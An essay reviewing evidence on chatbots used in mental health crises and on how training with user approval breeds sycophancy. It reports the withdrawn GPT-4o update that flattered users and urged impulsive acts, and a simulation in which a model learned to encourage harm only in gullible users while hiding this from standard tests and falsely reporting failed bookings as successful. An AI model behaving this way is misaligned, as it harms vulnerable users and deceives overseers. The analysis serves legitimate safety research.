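Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, surveyed 53 American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. They recruited through the website and newsletter of the non-profit Mental Health America and paid each person $50. Respondents described the occasion they remembered best, and 68% had used ChatGPT. The survey defined a crisis broadly, as distress that overwhelms a person's usual ways of coping. Many respondents had turned to the chatbot after a quarrel, a bereavement or a partner's infidelity, and four had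 been actively suicidal.

Of the respondents, 79% were somewhat or extremely satisfied that they had used the chatbot. Afterwards, 22% used a coping skill it had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. One respondent became calm enough to wait and call their regular therapist in the morning, and described the chatbot as "a life-saving bridge when I couldn't access anything else".

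About a third of respondents (32%) had no professional or peer they could reach at the time. Some of them had a therapist who wasn't available at night. For them, the realistic alternative was no support at all, so a chatbot that keeps someone calm until morning is valuable whether or not it can assess them properly. Others had people available but feared being judged (33%) or becoming a burden (26%). Ajmani and colleagues also interviewed 16 clinicians and mental health advocates, who stressed the importance of human contact. The researchers conclude that a chatbot should act as a bridge to other people, for example by helping the user choose one person to contact and work out what to say.

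The survey is weaker evidence that chatbots already do this. It had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the 38% who sought out another person would have done so anyway. It also relied on respondents' memories, because the researchers did not ask for transcripts. No respondent reported calling a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one. One person found the repeated recommendation frustrating and went to sleep.

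That last finding supports the complaint about stock referrals that Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues made in 2026, but the support isn't independent because Kaveladze and Ghosh also worked on this survey. Five of the survey's ten authors work for Microsoft, which sells a chatbot and would benefit if people came to see chatbots as a useful first step towards care.

### Similar benefits but unequal harms

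University researchers ran a larger survey a year later. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) analysed Reddit posts about using AI in distress, then turned the themes into questions for 202 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Everyone had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year and had experienced a serious mental health concern, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm or symptoms of a diagnosed condition. Just over half had wished to be dead or thought about killing themselves.

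Most of these people (71%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, and only 15% had received no professional care in the past year. Their most common reason for choosing a chatbot over a person was not wanting to burden or worry anyone (62%). Fewer said they had nobody they trusted to talk to (40%), could not afford professional help (31%) or could not get it soon enough (29%). About a fifth feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant worried that if they went into hospital, nobody could look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease.

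A shortage of therapists therefore explains only part of the demand. Someone who is afraid of wearing out her friends may still prefer the chatbot when a therapist is available. But 16% of participants used no support other than AI, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. If a chatbot misses a warning sign in one of these people, there may be nobody else to notice it.

Three-quarters of participants said their conversations were often or very often helpful or relieving, and only 3% said they were often or very often harmful or destabilising. Yet 54% reported that the chatbot had encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. This does not contradict the 3%, because the 54% includes people who met such behaviour only rarely. But it shows that many users can report behaviour that would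 worry a clinician and still rate the chatbot as helpful.

These behaviours were more common among the people at greatest risk. Among people with active suicidal thoughts in the past year, 67% reported at least one, compared with 44% of those without such thoughts. So did 19 of the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital. People with any suicidal thoughts reported about the same benefits as everyone else, but more exposure to harmful behaviour (d = 0.57) and more reliance on the chatbot (d = 0.47). How often people used AI for support did not explain the difference in exposure. People at greater risk may raise subjects that chatbots handle badly, or bad replies may have made some of them worse. A survey taken at a single point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

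Varadarajan and colleagues also tested whether the advice participants remembered getting was associated with what they said they did next. Nearly nine in ten remembered a suggestion to seek professional or crisis support, but those suggestions had no detectable association with contacting a professional. Participants who remembered a suggestion to contact a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. Chatbots may suggest friends mainly to users who have mentioned having them, which could explain the association. Still, the result is consistent enough with the idea of chatbots as a bridge to human support to justify an experiment.

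Survey respondents also said how a chatbot should answer someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. People with no recent suicidal thoughts clearly preferred replies that offered crisis resources or a connection to a human. People with two or more markers of risk had almost no such preference. So the users who most need a chatbot to involve somebody else may be the least pleased when it does.

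### What a helpfulness report leaves out

When a user says that a conversation helped, she is reporting how she felt afterwards and what she thinks caused it. She is the best authority on how she felt, so if she says she felt less alone, a researcher has no good reason to overrule her.

Such reports become misleading when researchers add them together, because the people who answer differ from those who do not. In an invented example, 1,000 people try a chatbot, and it helps 600 of them. Three-quarters of the people it helped keep using it, but only a tenth of the others do. A survey of current users would then reach 450 people the chatbot helped and 40 it did not. Even if everyone answered accurately, the survey would find that the chatbot helped 92% of users, although it helped only 60% of the people who tried it.

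Studies of enthusiasts come close to this example. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, collected diaries, chats and interviews from people who already used AI for emotional support at least once a week and took no mental health medication. Of 178 people who expressed interest, 61 were eligible, 32 started and 24 finished. The study is a good source on why regular users trust chatbots, which was its purpose, but it excluded people who tried a chatbot once and felt worse.

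Volunteered praise may also leave out people who had bad experiences. Haensch (2025), in *It Listens Better Than My Therapist*, analysed more than 10,000 comments on TikTok videos about using AI as a therapist. Nearly a fifth came from people describing their own use, and those comments were overwhelmingly positive. These people had watched a video on the subject and felt like writing about it. Someone whom a chatbot had embarrassed or frightened might not have watched the video or commented on it.

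The two surveys of people in distress avoided part of this problem because former users could answer them too. But they missed users who had died, and people who were in hospital or too unwell to spend 45 minutes on a questionnaire would rarely have taken part.

Even a representative survey would miss some failures, because users often cannot see them. The sleepless man in the earlier example, whose chatbot helped him plan a company, might rate the conversation five out of five. To report the failure, he would have to recognise that he might be manic, which is what the chatbot should have helped him consider. The same problem affects the 54% in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, because users can report that a chatbot reinforced an ungrounded belief only after they have stopped holding it.

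### An audit of 20,000 conversations

Clinicians who read the conversations can look for what the user missed. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a purpose-built generative chatbot from Slingshot AI. Four of the paper's six authors worked for Slingshot, and another had research funding from it. Half of the conversations were from September 2025 and half from December, and all the users had agreed to share their data for research.

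The chatbot Ash is meant to respond to signs of suicide risk or self-harm, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources when it confirms a risk. An AI judge read each conversation four times to find what the classifier had missed. In September, psychologists reviewed every conversation that the judge had flagged at least once and the classifier had not. This produced too many false alarms, so in December they reviewed only those the judge had flagged three or four times.

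| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the AI judge | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, and Ash gave no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The classifier therefore missed 80 genuine cases, and Ash provided crisis resources in 77 of them. One of the 77 is unusually good evidence of functional understanding. A user had explained a private code in which shapes stood for things such as suicidal thoughts, and colours for how close the user was to acting. The user later wrote a message only in code, which a person could not have understood without the earlier explanation. The classifier did not flag it, but Ash applied the explanation and gave crisis resources.

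One of the three failures shows how a user's verdict and an auditor's can differ. A user who had wanted to cut themselves wrote that the urge went away after talking with Ash. The psychologists counted the conversation as a failure because Ash had calmed the situation without mentioning any crisis resources, but it would have counted as a success in a satisfaction survey. Both verdicts are reasonable. The user had received crisis resources a week earlier and got them again three days later, so they may not have needed them that morning, but a chatbot that assumes this will sometimes be wrong.

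Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that the AI judge flagged. Many of those 800 were false alarms, which makes the rate look lower. Even counting all 456 conversations that the classifier caught, at most 536 were genuine, so the rate among genuine cases was at least 0.56%. Of the 80 genuine cases that the classifier missed, 3 were failures, or nearly 4%.

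All these rates leave out conversations that the judge missed. To check for such misses, psychologists read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the judge had classified them. They found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in each. The paper concludes that Ash fails in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only about 1% of conversations involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so a failure rate of 0.5% overall could mean that Ash fails in half of those. Six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%, by the method that the previous section applied to seven crises.

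The audit measured only whether Ash had provided crisis resources, not the quality of the rest of the conversation or what the user did next. The result also does not apply to ChatGPT or a companion app, which may lack the second layer of protection.

### A year with Ash

Slingshot has also followed some of Ash's users for up to a year. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety, recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Three of the five authors are current or former employees of Slingshot, another is an adviser who holds shares in the company, and the fifth has a research grant from it.

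After ten weeks, depression scores had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety scores by 0.79, and the improvement was still there at 12 months. Loneliness had also decreased, which is some evidence against the worry that chatbots make people withdraw from others.

The study had no comparison group, as the paper acknowledges. Participants' PHQ-9 scores averaged 15.45 at the start, with a standard deviation of 4.95. If the effect size uses that standard deviation, scores fell by about 4.6 points. In the Therabot trial, which also recruited through Meta, people on the waiting list improved by 4.22 points in eight weeks without any chatbot. The two samples differ, and Ash may well have helped, but a fall of this size could happen with little or no help from it.

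Individual results also varied a good deal around the average. In the researchers' statistical model, 57% of participants were "non-responders", 37% improved gradually and 6% improved quickly.

The study counted people as participants only if they completed at least one follow-up questionnaire, so its results leave out anyone who installed Ash, disliked it and never answered again. By the sixth week, only 217 of the 299 participants supplied scores, and depression had worsened in five of them, or 2.3%. The rate for the whole group would be 1.7% if none of the other 82 had got worse, and 29% if all of them had. The true rate is probably much nearer the lower figure. The researchers' checks for the effect of missing data found no significant differences, but those checks cannot include people who never answered a follow-up.

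Use of Ash also declined. In the first two weeks, 99% of participants had at least one session, compared with 72% in weeks five and six and 35% in the second half of the year. Some may have stopped because they felt better and others because Ash didn't help them, but usage records look the same in both cases.

Clinicians confirmed that Ash had directed users to appropriate help in all 76 sessions that its safety system flagged, and a check of 1,200 other sessions found no missed crisis. But the study, like the chatbot trials, excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, psychosis or severe addiction.

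### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI can observe far more people than any of these studies. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that another 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Ajmani and colleagues cite 800 million weekly users at the time, and 0.15% of that is the 1.2 million people a week mentioned earlier.

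The estimate shows how much crisis handling a general-purpose chatbot has to do, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. Suicidal thoughts are common, so a product with hundreds of millions of users will have many users who experience them. According to Ajmani and colleagues, 12.8 million American adults seriously considered suicide in 2023.

The number could also be much too high or much too low. OpenAI warns that when something is this rare, small changes in measurement can alter the estimate considerably. If its detector wrongly flagged one in every 2,000 users who were not suicidal, that would add about 400,000 people a week. But the figure for users counts only explicit signs, so it would leave out the woman who gave away her cat and paid her rent up to Friday.

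OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65% in real use, but it did not give the rate before the update. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. With 1.2 million people a week, the first would leave about 42,000 of them with an unsatisfactory reply and the second about 4,200. OpenAI defined what counted as satisfactory and measured its own product, so it had an interest in the result. However, it also had outside clinicians compare replies to difficult conversations, and they found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

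ChatGPT's models have changed several times since then, so the figures are out of date as a measure of its quality. The figures also describe only messages, and OpenAI did not report how many of the 1.2 million people went on to call a friend, see a doctor or attempt suicide.

### Two kinds of help that people liked

Relief at the end of a conversation can be real, but it is weak evidence of how the person will be doing a year later. Researchers have not yet followed chatbot users and a comparison group for long enough to know how often short-term relief and long-term outcomes differ. Two older programmes, both run by people, show that they can.

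The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in the 1930s, aimed to keep boys out of crime. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) describe its design in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*. Psychologists matched 650 boys, aged 5 to 13, into 325 similar pairs, and a coin toss decided which boy in each pair got the programme. Wartime shortages later reduced the sample to 253 pairs. For an average of five and a half years, a counsellor visited each boy in the programme about twice a month, advised his family, tutored him and took him on trips. The other boys got no special services.

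Joan McCord traced the men 30 years after the programme and published the results in 1978. Two-thirds of those who answered her questions about the programme said it had helped them, and some believed it had kept them out of prison. But compared with the men who had received nothing, more of the men in the programme had committed two or more crimes, and more had symptoms of alcoholism or signs of mental illness. They also had less prestigious jobs and were more likely to have died before 35.

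The men had reason to praise their counsellors. Each knew that a kind adult had taken an interest in him and how his own life had turned out, but he could not know how it would have turned out without the counsellor. McCord could estimate that from the other group.

The evidence of harm is weaker than the study's reputation suggests. McCord compared the groups on many outcomes, and some differences may have arisen by chance. The random assignment was imperfect, because 40 boys went into the same group as a brother and eight were matched only after the programme had started. Welsh and colleagues checked death records 72 years after the programme and found no significant difference in mortality: 231 men from the programme and 215 from the comparison group had died, at median ages of 69 and 70. The programme may have done no lasting harm to the men's health. But two earlier follow-ups had found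 no effect on crime, and McCord's found more repeat offending, so the men's gratitude was poor evidence that the programme had worked.

Single-session debriefing is closer to what happens with a chatbot. Soon after an accident or an assault, a counsellor asks the person to describe the event in detail and express what they felt, and explains which reactions are normal. In a trial reported in 1997, the psychiatrist Jonathan Bisson and three colleagues randomly assigned 133 burn patients to debriefing or no debriefing. Thirteen months later, 26% of the debriefed patients had post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 9% of the others. By chance, the debriefed group had started with more severe burns and more distress, which probably explains part of the gap. A later Cochrane review that combined this trial with others concluded that a single session does not prevent the disorder.

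People often appreciated debriefing. In a small trial by Lee, Slade and Lygo (1996), women who had miscarried found it helpful, but four months later they had adjusted no better than women who had not received it. Most people recover from a shock with time, so a patient who feels better after debriefing can easily credit the session with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

Defenders of debriefing object that its inventor meant it for groups of emergency workers, as one part of a longer programme, and that trials of a single session with an individual patient tested something else. This is a fair defence of the original method, but a weaker defence of a chatbot that invites someone to describe a traumatic event in detail, because the user may never return after that one conversation.

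## What happens when chatbots are trained or selected on user approval

Companies train chatbots on user approval and use it to decide which versions to release. If users approve of replies that are bad for them, later chatbots may produce more replies like those.

### How approval becomes a training signal

A language model that has only learned to predict text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this training for ChatGPT. The model first learns from examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to many prompts and each response gets a score. Training then makes the model more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

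People cannot score millions of responses by hand, so developers usually collect a smaller number of human judgements and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Typically, a person sees two replies to the same message and chooses the better one. The reward model gives each reply a number, called its reward, and developers adjust the model until the rewards fit people's choices. In the most common version, the predicted chance that people prefer one reply to another is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−g)), where g is the first reply's reward minus the second's.

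Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Suppose a man writes that everyone at work despises him, and raters choose a reply that agrees with him over one that questions the belief 60% of the time. The agreeing reply then gets a reward about 0.41 higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which training multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by e^(β × 0.41), where β describes how hard the developers push for reward. If the model agreed with the man 30% of the time before training, it would do so 39% of the time with β = 1 and 76% of the time with β = 5.

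Reward models do not always favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a mistaken suggestion from the user, and had publicly available reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. The human judgements behind these models therefore favoured the truth more often than not, at least on questions with a known answer. Agreement may be more tempting when raters can't check the facts, such as whether a man's colleagues despise him.

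Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is worse when users rate replies to their own messages, as they do with a thumbs-up button. They suspect this because people like replies that match their own beliefs.

Approval can also shape chatbots more slowly, without a reward model. In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version of its chatbot and compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. If the company keeps whichever version does better and repeats this for years, its chatbot will come to have the qualities that please people and bring them back, whether or not anyone intended it.

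### How an average hides a crisis

Suppose a company compares two chatbots on 1,000 conversations each, including five crises. Users give chatbot A an average of 4.5 out of 5 in ordinary conversations but 1 in every crisis. Chatbot B averages 4.3 in ordinary conversations and handles every crisis safely, but users in crisis rate it only 3, perhaps because they did not want to hear its questions.

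- Chatbot A averages (995 × 4.5 + 5 × 1) ÷ 1,000 = 4.48.
- Chatbot B averages (995 × 4.3 + 5 × 3) ÷ 1,000 = 4.29.

The company keeps A, which failed all five people in crisis. It would choose B only if at least 91 of the 1,000 conversations were crises, or if it counted each crisis at least 20 times.

In this example, anyone who looked at the crises separately would see the low ratings. But users often cannot tell that a chatbot has missed a danger, and some people in crisis like being agreed with. If all five users in crisis gave A a 5, its average would rise to 4.50, and even looking at the crises separately would not show the failure.

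This problem of averages mainly affects the choice between finished versions. Reinforcement learning scores individual replies to each message, so a model can learn to behave differently in a crisis. If users in crisis rate safe replies 3 and unsafe ones 1, training makes safe replies more likely, although five crisis examples in 1,000 may have little effect. Training makes the chatbot more dangerous if users in crisis prefer unsafe replies.

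### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model people used through ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI had relied on user approval both to train the update and to decide whether to release it. By OpenAI's account, the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update made several changes, including adding a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new model's results on standard tests looked good, and users in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and it released the update because users had responded positively. It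 finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes an early statement in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This explanation is plausible, and OpenAI had little reason to invent an embarrassing one, but the episode was not a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not report what a model with only the new reward signal would have done. User feedback after the release was also one of the signals that led OpenAI to reverse the update.

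### Learning which users will approve

The GPT-4o update was sycophantic towards users in general, which made it fairly easy to notice. Five months earlier, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown in a simulation that a model can learn to behave badly only with the users who reward it for doing so.

One study used language models to simulate users' ratings and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on those ratings. In one setting, a user told a therapy chatbot about a strong desire to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. When all the simulated users approved of encouragement, the model began encouraging drug use, theft and violence after a few rounds of training.

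Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users respond in this way. These users' background information implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them and to give the other 98% appropriate advice, because this earned the most approval overall. The result held even when the background did not describe the users as gullible.

Such a chatbot would be hard to detect. A reviewer who read 20 of its conversations, chosen at random, would have a 67% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user (0.98²⁰). Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse after the training than before.

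Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data often helped more. But in a separate travel-booking task, after this filtering, the model stopped falsely telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and instead tried to talk them out of booking.

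Williams and colleagues designed their susceptible users to reward bad advice, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would. The therapy conversations were also only one exchange long, and the models were much weaker than current ones. But the experiment shows that a small minority of such users can be enough to teach a model to give bad advice, so it is important to know what real users approve of.

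### What people approve of when the subject is their own life

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, even though readers had agreed that the writer of each post was in the wrong. Companies have since replaced many of these models, but the paper's experiments on people's reactions do not depend on which models are current.

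In the most realistic experiment, 800 American adults each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed GPT-4o to treat the user's actions either as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, or as the opposite. Afterwards, people who had talked to the agreeing chatbot felt 25% more strongly that they were in the right, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated the quality of its replies 9% higher, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

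A company comparing these two chatbots on approval would keep the agreeing one. However, the other chatbot was told to condemn what people had done, and a competent therapist would rarely do that either. The comparison included no neutral chatbot, so we cannot tell how much people liked agreement and how much they disliked condemnation. Cheng and colleagues also did not know who had been at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. In two further experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from posts on the Reddit forum, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Agreeing replies had the same kind of effect as before, but it was larger.

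Those further experiments also tested two possible safeguards. A neutral style affected people's judgement about as much as a warm, friendly one. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI, rather than a person, had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Reminding users that they are talking to a machine may therefore do little to protect them from the effects of its agreement.

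Ratings of real conversations suggest something similar. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, which employs two of the paper's four authors. The study used a language model to flag conversations that could weaken a user's own judgement. In some of these, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, called a user's partner "toxic", or wrote intimate messages for the user to send word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which risked distorting a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

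Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the flagged ones had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were much lower when the conversation showed that a user had already acted on Claude's words or adopted its value judgements, often with signs of regret. But when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, their ratings stayed above average. For example, a woman who sends her sister an angry message written by a chatbot may regret it soon afterwards, but if the chatbot has convinced her that her sister is plotting against her, she may be grateful because she believes it is true.

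These ratings come only from users who chose to give them, and each applies to a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that left the judgement to them. The classifier also made mistakes. Even so, if users clearly disliked such conversations at the time, they should have rated them below average.

### Why therapists sometimes withhold reassurance

A therapist may need to refuse a client something that would bring relief, such as when a client with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) seeks reassurance. For example, a man with OCD might drive over a bump and fear that he has hit someone. He asks a chatbot whether he would have noticed, it tells him that he almost certainly would have, and his fear subsides. But the fear returns an hour later when he remembers that the radio was on, and he asks again.

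The relief makes him more likely to ask next time. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, because ending something unpleasant rewards the behaviour. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* applies the idea to chatbots, which can supply the certainty that ends a person's distress and answer the same question as often as the person asks. A friend would eventually lose patience or need to sleep. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, a case report, similarly describes generative AI as an always-available source of reassurance that relieves distress in the short term but reinforces it in the long term.

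Treatment works against this cycle. *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* lists exposure and response prevention among the evidence-based treatments for OCD. In this treatment, the client faces whatever sets off the fear and refrains from the usual response. The man might drive the same road again without turning back to check or asking anybody about it. If he asks his therapist whether he could have hit someone, she might remind him that they agreed she would not answer that question.

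Suppose he asks the chatbot ten times in one evening and gives every reassuring answer a thumbs-up. A reward model would score all ten answers as successes, although the tenth question is evidence that the first nine answers had not helped for long. Each answer may be accurate and kind, but the harm comes from the repetition, which ratings of single replies do not capture. To respond well, the chatbot would need enough functional understanding to treat the tenth question differently from the first.

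The evidence that chatbots worsen OCD is still thin, since a theoretical framework and one case cannot show how often it happens. Under the framework, the effect should be weaker in conditions such as compulsive hair-pulling, where relief comes mainly from the act rather than from another party. Reassurance is also often the right response, so a chatbot that challenged everyone would be no more competent than one that always agreed. A woman with one specific worry about a new medicine, for example, may need a clear answer.

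### The incentive to keep people talking

Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, argue that the business of running a chatbot discourages this kind of restraint. They interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, eight of whom also kept diaries for four weeks.

According to Vecchione and colleagues, people who lack other support often start by using a chatbot for practical tasks and drift into personal matters. The chatbot validates what they say and often ends its reply with another question, which keeps the conversation going. Companies want this continued use. Therapy, by contrast, has gaps between sessions in which clients practise coping on their own, and therapists sometimes question a client's version of events. Vecchione and colleagues conclude that regulators should examine how companies design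 chatbots and what companies gain from long use, as well as how chatbots respond in a crisis.

Some participants described this pull. One complained that the chatbot "won't let you have the last word". Another said that its constant questions made her "spiral worse", and that talking to a human therapist resolved the problem. A man who often used a chatbot for hours noticed something like withdrawal when he cut down. Several had told their chatbots to stop flattering them but had to keep correcting the chatbots, which is hardest to do when one is upset. Participants also described real benefits, including immediate support without judgement and help putting feelings into words.

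The interviews are good evidence that some users experience chatbots this way, but weak evidence about why companies build them as they do. Participants were guessing at the companies' motives, and Vecchione and colleagues accept that training may produce sycophancy without anyone planning it. The sample was small and self-selected, and the researchers acknowledge that they began with the view that existing AI governance is inadequate.

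Continued use is not clear evidence of harm either, since people also return to things that help them. Human therapists have a financial reason to keep clients too, but many could easily replace one who recovers, since 60% of American therapists were taking no new patients in a 2022 survey that Vecchione and colleagues cite. A chatbot company, by contrast, loses a subscriber when a user recovers. A flat monthly fee weakens the incentive to prolong each conversation, because extra hours add costs without adding revenue, but the company still gains when a user does not cancel.

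Vecchione and colleagues also cite studies that suggest how approval and warmth might reinforce each other. In one, training language models to be warmer made them more sycophantic, especially when users said they were vulnerable. In another, prolonged use of sycophantic AI left people less satisfied with their interactions with other people. By contrast, users of the purpose-built chatbot Ash reported less loneliness over time, although that study had no comparison group. A chatbot's effect on people's relationships may well depend on how it behaves.

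### Remedies and whether they work

Developers still have good reason to pay attention to approval. As OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The user is often the first to know that a chatbot misread her question or forgot what she had just said, and people will not keep using a chatbot they dislike, however safe it is. But approval leaves out some of what matters, so developers also need other evidence.

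The simplest addition is a safety test that a chatbot must pass before anyone compares ratings. In the example above, the company would put both chatbots through several hundred simulated crises, reject A, and keep B despite its lower average. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B results look good. Some products already on the market did far better than others in the simulated crises described earlier, so commercial chatbots can be made safer, though these comparisons do not show which remedy produced the safer behaviour.

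Developers can also change the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing it by a penalty when a reply agrees with a user's false belief. In the example of the man who thinks his colleagues despise him, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the reward for agreeing, so the model would agree 30% of the time, the same as before training. Their analysis is theoretical, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method requires recognising both that a reply agrees with the user and that the user is wrong. This is feasible for trivia questions, but much harder when a woman says her husband is trying to control her.

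Another option is to reward other qualities as well as user approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to pick among them. Picking from more replies barely changed how often the chosen reply took over the user's judgement. Users' own ratings tended to favour such replies, so the broader criteria may have offset the effect of approval, but they did not make such replies much less common. This is only modest evidence, because the prompts were artificial and the model that graded the replies was inconsistent.

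Expert ratings can add knowledge that users lack. A clinician who reads the driver's tenth question can recognise a compulsion in what the driver sees as a sensible precaution. The clinicians who compared OpenAI's updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o found fewer undesirable answers from the newer model. That is evidence that developers can improve replies by clinicians' standards, but not that users fared better. Clinicians also disagree with one another, and if they rate single replies, they will miss harm that builds up over many replies.

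A company could help fill that gap by asking users a month later whether they were glad they had followed the chatbot's advice, and giving those answers more weight than the ratings made at the time. The low ratings from users who showed regret suggest that later answers contain information that immediate ratings lack. Later answers would still miss users who have come to hold a false belief, and they could not replace crisis tests. If five in 1,000 conversations are crises and 30% of users answer the follow-up, the company would hear from only one or two people in crisis per 1,000 conversations, and probably not from those who fared worst.

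Cheng et al. and Sharma et al. want developers to take long-term outcomes into account, but neither team tested whether training on those outcomes produces a better chatbot. A trial could randomly assign people with OCD to a chatbot trained on immediate ratings or one trained on how earlier users were doing after three months. Participants would probably like the second chatbot less at first, so the trial should also compare how much time each group spends on compulsions such as checking three months later.
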